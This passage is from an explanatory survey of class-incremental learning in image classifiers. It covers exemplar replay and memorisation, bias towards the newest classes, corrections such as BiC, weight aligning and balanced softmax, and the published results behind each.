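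The comparison heavily favours the frozen network, because the other methods trained a small ResNet-32 from scratch. A fairer baseline is SimpleCIL, which freezes a pre-trained transformer and uses the class averages directly as classifier weights, with no further training. It reached 64.4%, so pre-training accounts for most of the result, and replaying the averages added 4.4 points. The method needed the cap on the gradient, without which it fell to 58.8%, below SimpleCIL.

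Yin and colleagues say their memory takes no more space than 24 CIFAR images, but they count numbers rather than bytes. A feature vector has 768 numbers, which take 3,072 bytes at the usual 32-bit precision, the same as one CIFAR image. The memory therefore takes as much space as about 95 images, a twentieth of the usual 2,000. Neither figure includes the transformer, which is much larger than a ResNet-32.

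One average per class is enough only because the backbone is frozen. Yin and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on handwritten digits, one digit per task, and replayed one average image per old digit. Accuracy fell from 74.9% with no hidden layers to 67.7% with one and 61.6% with two. Deeper layers learn little from an average, so a network that learns its own features needs real, varied examples.

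A frozen backbone also cannot learn features that were missing from its pre-training. CIFAR-100 is an easy test in this respect, since ImageNet already contains school buses and Granny Smith apples. Zhou and colleagues point out that suitable pre-trained models are not always available, for example in face or speech recognition.

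## Does the network memorise the stored examples, and does that do harm?

With replay, a network trains on the same few old images repeatedly. If half of every batch comes from a memory of 2,000 exemplars and training makes 100 passes over the 5,000 images of a new task, the network sees each exemplar about 250 times during that task alone. It memorises them. Chaudhry and colleagues found that the loss on the stored images soon dropped to nearly zero. Researchers agree that this memorisation happens but disagree about whether it lowers accuracy on old images outside the memory.

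### New data as a regulariser

Chaudhry and colleagues argued that memorisation does little harm as long as the network also trains on new data. The network's weights then have to fit thousands of new images as well as the exemplars, which rules out many solutions that fit only the exemplars. They describe the new data as a regulariser, something that keeps a network from fitting its training examples too closely.

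In one experiment, a network learned to recognise the ten handwritten digits (task 1), then the same digits rotated by a fixed angle (task 2). The memory held one image per digit. After task 1, the network classified 85% of that task's test images correctly. Further training on the ten stored images alone reduced this to 40%. Training on the stored images and the rotated digits together preserved accuracy on task 1 better than training on the rotated digits alone, at every angle tested.

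The benefit depended heavily on the angle. With replay, accuracy on task 1 came out as follows:

| Rotation in task 2 | Task 2 images seen | Ten stored images | All task 1 training images | Task 1 test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1,000 | 100% | 85.6% | 86.2% |
| 10° | 20,000 | 100% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| 90° | 1,000 | 100% | 68.7% | 69.4% |
| 90° | 20,000 | 100% | 32.7% | 33.4% |

Accuracy on the stored images is perfect in every row, so it doesn't show how much the network has forgotten. The network also trained on the rest of task 1's training images earlier, but it classifies them no more accurately than test images. Any protection replay gives to individual images is limited to those still in the memory.

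More new data helped when the tasks were similar and hurt when they were not. Chaudhry and colleagues acknowledge this and report that adding the new data lowered accuracy from 40% to 30% for tasks that nearly contradict each other (an upside-down 2 can look like a 5).

Memorising less does not guarantee higher test accuracy. A-GEM uses exemplars only to correct the gradient on new data. After 1,000 images at 90°, it classified 73.3% of the stored images correctly, and its test accuracy was 52.1%, compared with 69.4% for replay.

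The digit experiment is a favourable test of the hypothesis because both tasks contain the same ten classes. A slightly rotated 7 is still a 7, so task 2 supplies thousands of new examples of the classes the network has to remember. In class-incremental learning, the new task contains different classes, such as maples after oaks, so it supplies no new examples of the old ones.

### Replay stops at the edge of the old solution

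Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021) examined memorisation in the class-incremental setting in *Rehearsal revealed* and were less optimistic. They split MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each, and used the first five tasks of Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with five classes per task. The memory held 50 exemplars per task for MNIST and 100 per task for the other two datasets. Each batch had ten new images and ten exemplars.

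Picture each possible setting of the network's weights as a point on a map, with the loss as the height of the ground. Let $w_1$ be the weights after task 1 and $w_2$ the weights after learning task 2 with replay. Verwimp and colleagues measured the loss on task 1 along the straight line between them:

$$w(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,w_1 + \alpha\,w_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Averaged over 100 runs with different starting weights and memories, the loss on task 1's test images rose steadily along the line from $w_1$ to $w_2$, and also from $w_1$ to the weights after all five tasks. If the networks at each end were in separate valleys, the loss would rise and then fall. The loss also had no peak between two networks trained with different random exemplars.

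So replay keeps the network in the low-loss region it reached in task 1, which helps explain why such small memories work. Replay beat plain finetuning by 60 points of average accuracy on MNIST, 9 on CIFAR-10 and 7 on Mini-ImageNet.

The network can end up in a part of the valley where it fits the stored exemplars but does poorly on test images. On Mini-ImageNet, the loss at the end of the line was zero on task 1's exemplars but high on task 1's test images. On CIFAR-10, where training made a single pass over each task, the network had not memorised the exemplars much after task 2, but it had after task 5. More tasks and more passes both seem to increase memorisation.

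Suppose, as a one-dimensional example, that the loss on oaks in general stays low until some weight reaches 3, while the loss on the stored oaks stays low until it reaches 5. The new task pulls the weight towards 10, and training stops near 5, where the rising loss on the stored oaks balances that pull. The loss on the stored oaks is still low there, but the loss on oaks in general is already high. A weight of 2 would have kept both losses low. Memorisation does harm here because the new task pulls the weight into the range between 3 and 5, where a low loss on the stored oaks no longer means a low loss on oaks in general.

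When task 2 begins, the loss on the exemplars is close to zero, so they contribute almost nothing to a training step, while the new images produce large gradients. The network therefore takes large steps towards the solution that finetuning would find. The loss on the exemplars rises until the two gradients balance, and the network then moves in small steps along the side of the low-loss valley.

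Verwimp and colleagues conclude that new data regularises old knowledge only when the tasks are closely related, and otherwise pulls the network towards the edge. This fits both their own results and the digit results at 90°. Both groups agree that replay beats finetuning, so the dispute is mostly about how similar the tasks are. In class-incremental learning, the new classes can be very different from the old ones.

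### Stepping back from the edge

If the network stops at the edge of the valley, a few extra steps on the memory alone should move it back inwards. Verwimp and colleagues tried this after each task, with ten passes per task to encourage memorisation. Final accuracy without and with the extra steps was:

| Dataset | 100 exemplars in total | 500 exemplars | 1,000 exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 72.9% → 82.3% | 87.1% → 90.0% | 90.2% → 91.8% |
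| CIFAR-10 | 46.7% → 47.4% | 65.1% → 66.2% | 70.7% → 70.8% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 25.7% → 29.8% | 39.7% → 42.3% | 46.6% → 47.4% |

The gain is large only for MNIST with a tiny memory, and on CIFAR-10 it is within the variation between runs. The figures also somewhat overstate the gain, because the researchers tried up to 50 extra steps and reported the best number for each case.

Steps on the memory alone also reduce the network's preference for the newest classes, because the memory was divided equally among the tasks. This could explain the gains. The experiment does not separate this effect from that of moving away from the edge.

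Training on the memory alone helped here, although it cut accuracy from 85% to 40% in the digit experiment. The amount of training probably matters. The best results came from 20 steps or fewer, and for MNIST the researchers used a step size ten times smaller than in their main experiments. A short correction can move the weights inwards, but prolonged training has only the exemplars to fit.

Theoretical work on linear models also suggests that the effect of replay depends on how similar the tasks are. *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (2025) compares mixing old samples into training on the new task with revisiting the old tasks one by one afterwards, which gives less forgetting and lower error when the tasks are dissimilar. A hybrid of the two methods beat ordinary replay in deep networks. In the linear model of He and colleagues, when there are more parameters than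 samples, replaying more samples does not always improve memory of old tasks and can raise the average error, especially when the tasks are dissimilar. Making the model much larger weakens both effects.

### Repeating and altering the exemplars

Zhang, Bifet and colleagues (2022), in *Repeated Augmented Rehearsal*, studied online learning, where the network sees each new image in only one batch. They showed that replay with equal numbers of new images and exemplars per batch amounts to minimising

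$$\sum_{\text{new images}} \ell \;+\; \beta\lambda \sum_{\text{exemplars}} \ell, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{images in the new task}}{\text{exemplars in the memory}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one image. With 5,000 new images and 2,000 exemplars, $\lambda$ is 2.5, which is also the average number of times the network trains on each exemplar in one pass. The factor $\beta$ is 1 at the start of a task and falls as new images replace old ones in the memory. With tasks of equal size, it falls to 1/3 by the end of task 2 but only to 9/11 by the end of task 10. The old exemplars get more weight as tasks accumulate, and Zhang and colleagues expect memorisation to get worse.

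They call the extra weight a bias because joint training weights every image equally. The term is a little unfair, because in task 10 of the running example 2,000 exemplars stand in for 45,000 old images, and each would need a weight of 22.5 to make up for the missing ones. The danger comes from repeating the same images so often.

Online learners also underfit, because one gradient step per batch is too few. A common remedy is to take several steps on each new batch, drawing fresh exemplars each time. When Zhang and colleagues took ten steps, the loss on the new batch was 10 to 100 times lower than the loss on the exemplars after about the fifth. The new images then hardly affected the gradient, so the network was trained much as if on the memory alone. This supports the idea that new data acts as a regulariser, but only while the network still has something to learn from it.

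On the first two tasks of Mini-ImageNet, with ten gradient steps per batch, the loss was 7.9 on old test images and 2.1 on the stored examples. Over the full sequence of tasks, repeating steps on each batch lowered accuracy from 20.0% to 17.8%.

Repeated augmented rehearsal keeps the ten training steps but randomly alters every image before each one, for example by rotating it, shifting it or changing its contrast. This is called data augmentation and is standard in ordinary training. The network never sees quite the same stored oak twice, so it cannot lower the loss by remembering exact pixels and has to label a range of similar images correctly. Augmenting the new images also keeps their loss from dropping sharply over the ten steps. The method assumes that the alterations preserve the class, so it can tilt an oak but should not turn a 6 upside down, which would make it a 9.

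The accuracies below were measured with 2,000 exemplars. The 50-pass results come from the easier offline setting, in which the learner keeps all of the current task's data while it trains.

| Dataset | $\lambda$ | One pass, replay | One pass, repeated augmented | 50 passes, replay | 50 passes, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 1.25 | 19.0% | 27.8% | 17.0% | 28.3% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 2.5 | 20.0% | 30.0% | 20.4% | 32.6% |
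| CORe50 (objects) | 6 | 24.0% | 39.3% | 30.2% | 44.5% |
| CLRS (aerial scenes) | 1.125 | 18.7% | 28.6% | 33.5% | 35.7% |

On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, 50 passes without augmentation gave no real improvement in generalisation over a single pass. With augmentation, many passes did as well as the online method or better.

Repeated training steps and augmentation both mattered in the online setting. Repeated steps without augmentation lowered accuracy on three of the four datasets, and so did augmentation with a single step, because the network then learned too little. Augmenting only the stored examples raised Mini-ImageNet accuracy from 20.0% to 27.4%, augmenting only the new images raised it to 24.5%, and augmenting both raised it to 30.0%. Training with ten steps per batch took 2,345 seconds, compared with 277 for plain replay.

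The ratio $\lambda$ only partly predicts the benefit of augmentation. CORe50 has the highest ratio and gained the most from augmentation over 50 passes, while CLRS has the lowest and gained 2.2 points. But CIFAR-100 has nearly the same ratio as CLRS and gained 11.3 points. Since augmentation also helps ordinary training, some of the improvement may have little to do with the memory.

Zhang and colleagues also used a small controller to choose the number of steps and the strength of augmentation. They designed it to keep accuracy on the exemplars near a target such as 90%, treating higher accuracy as a warning sign. As tasks accumulated, it generally chose fewer steps and stronger augmentation, in line with the theory. It raised Mini-ImageNet accuracy by another 2 points but made training much slower.

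### How far more exemplars can close the gap

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Drift and Dependence*, derive an upper limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's loss on all possible images of its tasks and its loss on the images it trained on, including the exemplars. For $T$ tasks, with $m$ exemplars per old task and $n$ images in the new one, the limit has the form

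$$\text{gap} \;\le\; (T-1)\sqrt{2\sigma^2 K} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2 I}{N_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{(T-1)/m + 1/n}$$

where $\sigma$ describes how widely the loss varies. They can compute it at any layer of the network, and $K$ and $I$ depend on which layer they choose.

$K$ measures drift. The exemplars are a random sample of the old images, so they are typical as raw images and their drift is zero. Drift can arise only once the network has transformed them into features. Because the network has adjusted its features to fit the exemplars, the features of the stored oaks may no longer resemble those of other oaks.

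$I$ measures how strongly the weights above the chosen layer depend on the particular training images. If a different random set of exemplars would have produced almost the same weights, $I$ is small. A network that has memorised its exemplars carries a lot of information about them, which makes $I$ large.

More new data cannot make up for a small memory, because the number of stored exemplars limits the effective sample size $N_{\text{eff}}$. With ten tasks, 200 exemplars per old task and 5,000 new images, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 22.1, and unlimited new images would raise it only to 22.2. Doubling the exemplars to 400 per task raises it to 44, and keeping every old image raises it to 500. If $I$ stays the same, the second term is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of exemplars, so halving the term takes about four times as many exemplars.

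Gong and colleagues checked this on eight simulated tasks with a linear model, where they could calculate the true gap. Adding new data reduced the gap only to a floor, which fell in proportion to $m^{-0.44}$ as the memory size $m$ grew. The theory's square-root term alone would give $m^{-0.5}$.

When the number of tasks increased from two to sixteen, the average gap per task rose from 0.0045 to 0.0156, even though the sample-size term, averaged in the same way, fell. Gong and colleagues attribute the rise to drift and to dependence that builds up from task to task. The limit is much too loose to predict the size of the gap in a real network, but it is useful for showing which quantities matter. It applies to the gap between training and test loss, which can grow or shrink without a matching change in forgetting.

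They did find that forgetting was strongly linked to the direction of the gradients. On CIFAR-100 with ordinary replay, they compared the gradient from each old task's data with the gradient from the new task. The more closely the two gradients aligned, the less the network forgot, with a correlation of −0.95 after they controlled for the age of the old task and the position of the new one. The link was weaker on Tiny ImageNet (−0.80) and practically absent for iCaRL, which combines exemplars with distillation.

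### Why some classes suffer more than others

Tamajo and colleagues studied 1,200 training steps in which a network learned new classes with replay on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The memory kept the same share of every old class's images, either 8%, 20% or 40%.

Forgetting was still very uneven. On a scale where 1 means total loss of a class, the most and least forgotten classes differed by about 0.6 on average on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on Tiny ImageNet. The more forgotten half of the classes also averaged about 0.25 more forgetting than the other half, so the unevenness was not due to a few unusual classes.

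To explain the differences, they compared two gradients for each old class $c$ during training: $g_c$, computed on all its original training images, and $r_c$, computed on its exemplars. The difference $b_c = r_c - g_c$ is the error that comes from having only the exemplars. They then measured how far any gradient $v$ works against the class:

$$\text{Interference}_c(v) = -\,\frac{v \cdot g_c}{\|g_c\|}$$

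A positive value means that $v$ opposes the update the class needs. They built three coefficients by adding up interference over the course of training:

- The self-induced coefficient (SIC) uses the class's own error $b_c$.
- The cross-class coefficient (CIC) uses the errors of all the other old classes.
- The new-dataset coefficient (NIC) uses the gradient from the new classes, restricted to the output weights of class $c$.

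SIC is closely tied to memorisation. Suppose the full data of the oak class gives a gradient of $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. If the stored oaks give the same gradient, the error and the interference are both zero. If the network has memorised the stored oaks, their gradient is near zero, so the error is about $(-3, -4)$ and the interference is about 5. The update then lacks almost all of the correction that the full data would give.

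Tamajo and colleagues tested how well each coefficient ranked the old classes by forgetting. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation:

| Predictor | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| SIC | 0.86–0.88 | 0.56–0.68 |
| NIC | 0.65–0.75 | 0.46–0.53 |
| CIC | 0.19–0.20 | 0.36–0.40 |
| All three combined | 0.88–0.91 | 0.72–0.77 |

SIC predicts best on both datasets. NIC adds little on CIFAR-100 once SIC is known, because the two mostly pick out the same classes.

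Tamajo and colleagues point out that SIC's good predictions do not prove that it causes forgetting. When the exemplars are memorised, SIC is roughly the length of the gradient on the real old images, and that gradient is large when the network misclassifies them. Some of the correlation may therefore arise because SIC measures forgetting that has already happened. However, SIC and the other coefficients predicted the final ranking almost as well when the researchers used only the early part of training, which suggests that this does not explain the whole correlation.

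They also ran a more controlled test, repeating the same training step with the same exemplars, starting weights and random seed, and changing only the new classes. A class tended to have a higher SIC in the runs where the new classes interfered with it more (correlations between 0.40 and 0.76). This suggests that the same stored examples of oaks can be an adequate substitute for all oaks when the new class is buses but a poor one when it is maples, much as Verwimp and colleagues would expect.

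Storing more images of the classes with high SIC would be a difficult remedy to apply, because calculating SIC requires all the original images, which the learner no longer has, and its value depends on which classes come next. Tamajo and colleagues suggest that evening out the interference from new classes during training may be more practical, though they have not tested it.

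## Why do predictions still favour the newest classes, and how is that corrected?

Even with replay, networks label many images of old classes as new ones. In *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 in five tasks of 20 classes each, with 2,000 stored exemplars. The network misclassified 5,360 of the 8,000 test images from the 80 old classes, and it assigned 4,027 of those to the 20 newest classes. It misclassified only 314 of the 2,000 test images from the new classes.

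Distillation did not correct the bias toward new classes. It reduced confusions among old classes from 1,333 to 1,012, but the number of old-class images labelled as new classes rose to 4,314. The distillation loss compares only the outputs for old classes, so labelling an old-class image as a new class does not increase this loss as long as the old-class scores keep their proportions.

### From unequal counts to unequal logits

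In task 10 of the running example, each new class has 500 training images and each old class has about 22, so the ten new classes make up 71% of the training images but only 10% of the test images.

Cross-entropy builds these proportions into the network. The gradient on a class's bias $b_c$ is $p_c - y_c$ summed over the training images, and training settles where that sum is zero:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_c(x_i) = \frac{n_c}{N}$$

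Here $n_c$ is the number of images of class $c$ and $N$ is the total. The average predicted probability is therefore about 7.1% for maple (new) and 0.3% for oak (old), which matches the training pool but is badly wrong for a test set with equal numbers of images per class.

The weight vectors shift the same way. Each maple image pushes the maple weight vector in the direction of the image's feature vector, and this happens 500 times per pass, compared with 22 times for oaks. Zhao and colleagues found that the weight vectors of all classes had roughly equal lengths after task 1, but those of the new classes were much longer after every later task. Masana and colleagues show the same pattern in both weights and biases, and call the result "task-recency bias". Since $w_c \cdot h = \|w_c\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta_c$, where $\theta_c$ is the angle between the two vectors, a longer weight vector gives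 a higher logit for any image whose feature vector points in even roughly the same direction.

Take a test photograph of an oak with a feature vector of length 10, and ignore the bias terms and all classes but two:

| Class | Weight length | Cosine with the image | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak (old) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 8 | 27% |
| Maple (new) | 1.5 | 0.6 | 9 | 73% |

The image's feature vector points more closely along the oak weights, and with equal weight lengths oak would win by 8 to 6. Correcting for the class counts also favours oak. The network's odds on oak against maple are $e^{8-9} = 0.37$. If those odds are right for the training pool, where maples outnumber oaks 22.5 to 1, such features must be about eight times as common among oaks as among maples. On a balanced test set, the probability of oak should then be 89%.

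*Large Scale Incremental Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested how much of the accuracy loss comes from the final layer, using the same five-task split. Replay with distillation ended at 40.3%. Freezing the backbone and retraining only the final layer on all the training images, old ones included, raised this to 60.9%. Zhao and colleagues reached 70.1% with joint training, so a better final layer removes roughly two thirds of the shortfall and the rest lies in the features. The 20-point gain is not purely due to balanced data, because the retrained layer also saw thousands of old images that were no longer in memory.

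### Five corrections

**Nearest-mean classification.** iCaRL's rule ignores the final layer's weights. With $P_y$ for the exemplars of class $y$, it reads:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y \|\varphi(x) - \mu_y\|, \qquad \mu_y = \frac{1}{|P_y|}\sum_{p\in P_y}\varphi(p)$$

Rebuffi and colleagues scale features and means to length 1, so the decision doesn't depend directly on the number of training images or the length of a weight vector. If the class means in the example point the same way as the weights, the squared distances are 0.4 to oak and 0.8 to maple. iCaRL also recomputes the means from the stored images as the backbone changes. The nearest-mean rule raised the stage average by about 5 points with ten classes per task and about 20 with two, compared with using the network's own outputs.

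*End-to-End Incremental Learning* (Castro, Marín-Jiménez and colleagues, 2018) introduces EEIL, which addresses the bias towards new classes with **balanced fine-tuning**. The network first trains on all the available data for 40 passes. Each new class is then cut down to the size of the old ones, $n = \lfloor K/c \rfloor$ images per class for a memory of $K$ images and $c$ stored classes, and the network trains for another 30 passes with a learning rate that starts ten times lower. A temporary distillation loss on the new classes' outputs keeps the network from forgetting what it has just learned about them.

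On ten tasks, the extra phase raised the average over tasks 2 to 10 from 53.7% to 58.1%. With stronger data augmentation in both versions, the gain was larger, from 57.9% to 64.0%. We would expect this if repeating a few thousand images encourages memorisation.

Castro and colleagues argue that nearest-mean classification should fail when classes look alike, because their means are nearly the same. On ten kinds of vehicle, learned two at a time, EEIL had an average accuracy of 73.3%, compared with 47.5% for iCaRL, which uses the nearest-mean rule. But a version of iCaRL that used the network's own outputs scored about the same as iCaRL itself, so the nearest-mean rule probably didn't cause its lower accuracy.

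**A learned linear correction.** BiC, the method of Wu and colleagues, leaves the old-class logits alone and adjusts all the new ones with two numbers:

$$q_k = \begin{cases} z_k & \text{old classes}\\ \alpha z_k + \beta & \text{new classes}\end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = -0.5$, for instance, the maple logit falls from 9 to 6.7, so the model predicts oak. BiC learns $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by minimising cross-entropy on a small balanced set held out of training. The exemplars used in training would give poor estimates because they cover a narrower region of feature space than their classes do.

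Final accuracy rose from 40.3% to 56.7%, but this required holding out a tenth of the exemplars, which is two or three images per old class in the last task. Holding out more reduced the gain, and accuracy was 51.2% with 40% held out. The gain also depends on the setting. In the ten-task comparison by Masana and colleagues, BiC with herded exemplars beat plain replay by about 6 points, and some of that may come from its distillation.

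A correction that uses a single $\alpha$ and $\beta$ treats all old classes the same. *Dataset Knowledge Transfer for Class-Incremental Learning without Memory* (2021) reports that average scores differ between classes learned in different tasks, and fits a separate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each task.

**Weight aligning (WA).** Zhao and colleagues need no held-out images. After training, they multiply the new-class logits by the ratio of the average weight lengths:

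$$\gamma = \frac{\text{mean}\,\|w_{\text{old}}\|}{\text{mean}\,\|w_{\text{new}}\|}$$

In the example, $\gamma$ is 1/1.5, so the maple logit drops to 6. WA raised final accuracy from 43.3% to 50.8% for replay alone, and from 42.9% to 59.2% for replay with distillation. So distillation improved accuracy only after the correction, by more than 8 points. It had preserved the ranking among the old classes, but the new-class logits were too high for this to improve accuracy.

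Weight length is only a stand-in for logit size. When features are never negative, large negative weights make a vector longer without raising any logit, so Zhao and colleagues also clip the final layer's weights to be positive during training. This helped on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Clipping also prevents negative logits, which multiplying by a $\gamma$ below 1 would raise. Forcing all weight vectors to the same length during training worked much less well (46.0%). Zhao and colleagues suspect that the bias then moves into the backbone, where it is harder to undo.

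**Balanced softmax.** The last correction puts the class counts into the training loss. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, developed it for datasets where some classes are far more common than others. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class given an image is proportional to how likely the image is within the class, times how common the class is. If only the second factor differs between training and test, the training loss should be

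$$L = -\log\frac{n_y e^{z_y}}{\sum_j n_j e^{z_j}}$$

and the test-time prediction should use the ordinary softmax. During training, each maple logit gets a bonus of $\ln 500 = 6.2$ and each oak logit one of $\ln 22.2 = 3.1$, so the network can match the counts without lengthening the maple weights. To produce the totals of 8 and 9 from the example, the logits themselves would be 4.9 for oak and 2.8 for maple, and the test-time softmax gives oak its 89%.

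Ren and colleagues report that balanced softmax generally improves accuracy at moderate imbalance, such as 200 to 1 on CIFAR-10, but that training becomes difficult at 26,148 to 1. Replay's imbalance of 22 to 1 is well within the manageable range. Balanced softmax has since improved several class-incremental methods on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

They also warn against combining the loss with class-balanced sampling, because that corrects for the imbalance twice. This matters for replay because if half of every batch comes from the memory, a new class appears 9 times as often as an old one instead of 22 times, and the bonuses should be calculated from the 9. A deeper problem is that the loss assumes each class's training images are representative of its test images. No formula based on class counts can make 22 stored images of oaks representative of all oaks.

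### How the corrections compare

Zhao and colleagues compare four of the methods. The CIFAR-100 figures are averages over all stages except the first. The ImageNet figures are top-5 accuracy after the last of ten tasks, where a prediction counts as correct if the true class is among the five highest-scoring classes.

| Method | CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | ImageNet, 100 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
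|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 63.3% | 61.6% | 59.7% | 63.8% | 44.0% |
| EEIL | 63.7% | 63.6% | 63.4% | 80.2% | 52.3% |
| BiC | 65.1% | 63.5% | 62.1% | 84.4% | 73.2% |
| WA | 66.6% | 64.5% | 62.6% | 84.1% | 81.1% |
| Joint training | 70.1% | 70.1% | 70.1% | 95.1% | 89.1% |

The choice hardly matters on CIFAR-100 but matters a great deal with 1,000 classes. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the number of similar classes. With about a hundred dog breeds spread over ten tasks, many boundaries separate nearly identical classes, so a small shift towards the new classes misclassifies many images. The imbalance ratio cannot explain the difference, because it is about 58 to 1 in both ImageNet columns.

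Other researchers try to prevent the bias during training. *SS-IL* (2020) computes the softmax for new images over the new classes only, and for exemplars over the old classes only. A maple image then produces no gradient for the oak logit, but the classification loss also never compares oaks with maples. Mittal, Galesso and Brox, in *Essentials for Class Incremental Learning*, use the same separate softmax for new images, and add batches with equal numbers of images from every class, for which the softmax covers all classes. They found that separating the softmax did not remove the bias completely, and they also lowered the learning rate in later tasks.

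### Does the order of the images matter too?

All of these methods attribute the bias to differences in the number of training images per class. Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Temporal Imbalance of Positive and Negative Supervision in Class-Incremental Learning*, argue that timing also matters. They point out that among old classes with equal numbers of exemplars, the earlier ones tend to have lower recall (the network recognises fewer of their images) and higher precision (its predictions of those classes are more often right).

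Their model gives each class $k$ a score after $N$ training images:

$$Q_k[N] = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\lambda^{N-n}\,a_k[n]$$

Here $a_k[n]$ is $+1$ if image $n$ belongs to class $k$ and $-1$ otherwise, and $\lambda$, a number below 1, makes older images count less. Suppose the network sees two oaks, then two elms, then two maples, with $\lambda = 0.5$. Although each class has had two images, the scores are −0.89 for oak, −0.61 for elm and 0.52 for maple.

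Their Temporal-Adjusted Loss uses the score to soften the push that images of other classes exert on a class:

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{z_y}}{e^{z_y} + \alpha\sum_{k\neq y} w_k\,e^{z_k}}, \qquad w_k = \left(\frac{Q_k}{Q_{\max}}\right)^r$$

In this version, negative signals also lower a class's score less when it is already low and not at all when it is zero, so the score never becomes negative. The constant $\alpha$ makes the loss equal to ordinary cross-entropy when the classes are balanced and well mixed.

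On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks with 2,000 exemplars, the loss raised the final accuracy of plain replay from 42.4% to 47.6% at the best of 20 settings. Accuracy was higher than with cross-entropy at 16 settings and lower at the four with $r = 5$. Ma and Zhu also added the loss to five existing methods, with 20 exemplars per class. Final accuracy rose by 1 to 3.5 points on CIFAR-100, and on ImageNet-100 iCaRL went from 24.4% to 32.8%. Because iCaRL classifies by nearest mean, its improvement must come from better features, which is good evidence that the bias affects more than the final layer.

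The evidence that order itself is the cause is weaker. With the best setting, $\lambda = 0.995$, an image's influence on the score halves every 138 images, while one pass in task 10 contains 7,000. By the end of that task, a class from task 1 and a class from task 8 with equal numbers of exemplars should have nearly equal scores. For most of training, the loss therefore responds to how often a class has appeared recently, which is close to the familiar imbalance in counts. The backbone has also changed over more tasks since the earlier classes were learned, which could explain their lower recall even if the order of positive and negative signals had no effect.

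### Right class, wrong task

The weight-length explanation can be tested directly by making all the weight vectors the same length and seeing whether the errors go away. Larue (2026), in *When Neural Collapse Fails to Route*, studied ProNC, a method that gives every class a vector of length 1, keeps the same angle between every pair, and adds vectors as new classes arrive.

On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, with only 200 exemplars, the network classified 85.5% of test images correctly when it was given the task number and 41.7% when it was not. Without the task number, it predicted a class from the wrong task for 57.2% of images. When the task was right, the class was also right about 97% of the time. Almost all the errors were therefore wrong-task errors, in a classifier that cannot have a weight-length bias. These errors need not all favour the newest task, since mistaking an oak from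 task 1 for an elm from task 4 also counts.

At the end of training, the network assigned nearly every stored exemplar to the right task, so the exemplars show almost none of its preference for the newest classes. When Larue tried to correct this preference by fitting a bias for each task on the exemplars and their labels, accuracy fell from 41.7% to 29.9%. BiC benefits from a similar correction, but fits it on images held out of training. With 200 exemplars for 100 classes, holding out a tenth would give only 20 images for fitting, fewer than one per class.

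Larue's own correction, Reliability-Calibrated Routing, adds a second score for each class: how far the image lies from the class's centre, relative to how spread out the class is. The old centres come from the old backbone, so the method first fits a linear map from the previous features to the current ones and moves the centres with it. The final score is a weighted sum

$$s = (1-\omega)\,\mathcal{N}[s_{\text{fixed}}] + \omega\,\mathcal{N}[s_{\text{distance}}], \qquad \omega = \frac{q}{q+1}$$

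where $s_{\text{fixed}}$ measures alignment with the fixed vectors, $\mathcal{N}$ puts both scores on the same scale for each image, and $q$ is the number of classes per task. Accuracy without the task number changed as follows:

| Dataset | 200 exemplars | 500 exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 66.1% → 70.4% | 72.2% → 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.7% → 49.7% | 48.7% → 53.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 25.8% → 31.4% | 26.6% → 32.2% |

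The CIFAR-100 gain disappeared without the linear map, so much of the problem seems to be that the fixed vectors no longer match the old classes' current positions. The method estimates each class's spread from the memorised exemplars but deliberately shrinks the differences in spread. Even after the correction, 48.6% of CIFAR-100 predictions with 200 exemplars were for classes from the wrong task.

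### Why removing this bias is not calibration

Many of these papers use "calibration" to mean bias correction. *Dataset Knowledge Transfer* calls BiC's $\alpha$ and $\beta$ "calibration parameters", and Ma and Zhu classify weight aligning as "output layer calibration". Neither use refers to the match between confidence and accuracy, and a model can be biased towards new classes without being poorly calibrated in that sense, or vice versa.

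A model can be overconfident without favouring new classes. Suppose a test set has 900 images of old classes and 100 of new ones, and the model predicts an old class 900 times and a new class 100 times. It shows no preference for new classes, but if it is right on 60% of each group and its average confidence is 90%, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Doubling every logit would increase the overconfidence without changing any prediction. For example, if oak and maple are the only classes and their logits are 8 and 6, oak has a probability of 88%. Doubling the logits to 16 and 12 raises that probability to 98%.

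BiC and WA also adjust only the new-class logits, so they cannot change the odds between two old classes. Suppose oak and elm are both old classes, and the network gives an oak image a logit of 8 for oak and 11 for elm. The odds are 20 to 1 in favour of elm both before and after the correction.

Mittal and colleagues use a training scheme that targets the bias directly, but they still report an expected calibration error of 10 points on CIFAR-100. Heavy data augmentation cut this error to 1.8 points and raised average accuracy from 66.4% to 71.7%. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully certain, halved the calibration error but lowered accuracy to 63.1%.

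## How do networks that grow with each task work?

Bias correction adjusts the scores a network assigns, but each new task still overwrites the backbone that produces the features. Growing networks keep the old backbone and add new parts beside it. The best-known design is Dynamically Expandable Representation (DER) (Yan, Xie and He, 2021), which is unrelated to Dark Experience Replay, also abbreviated DER.

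### One backbone per task

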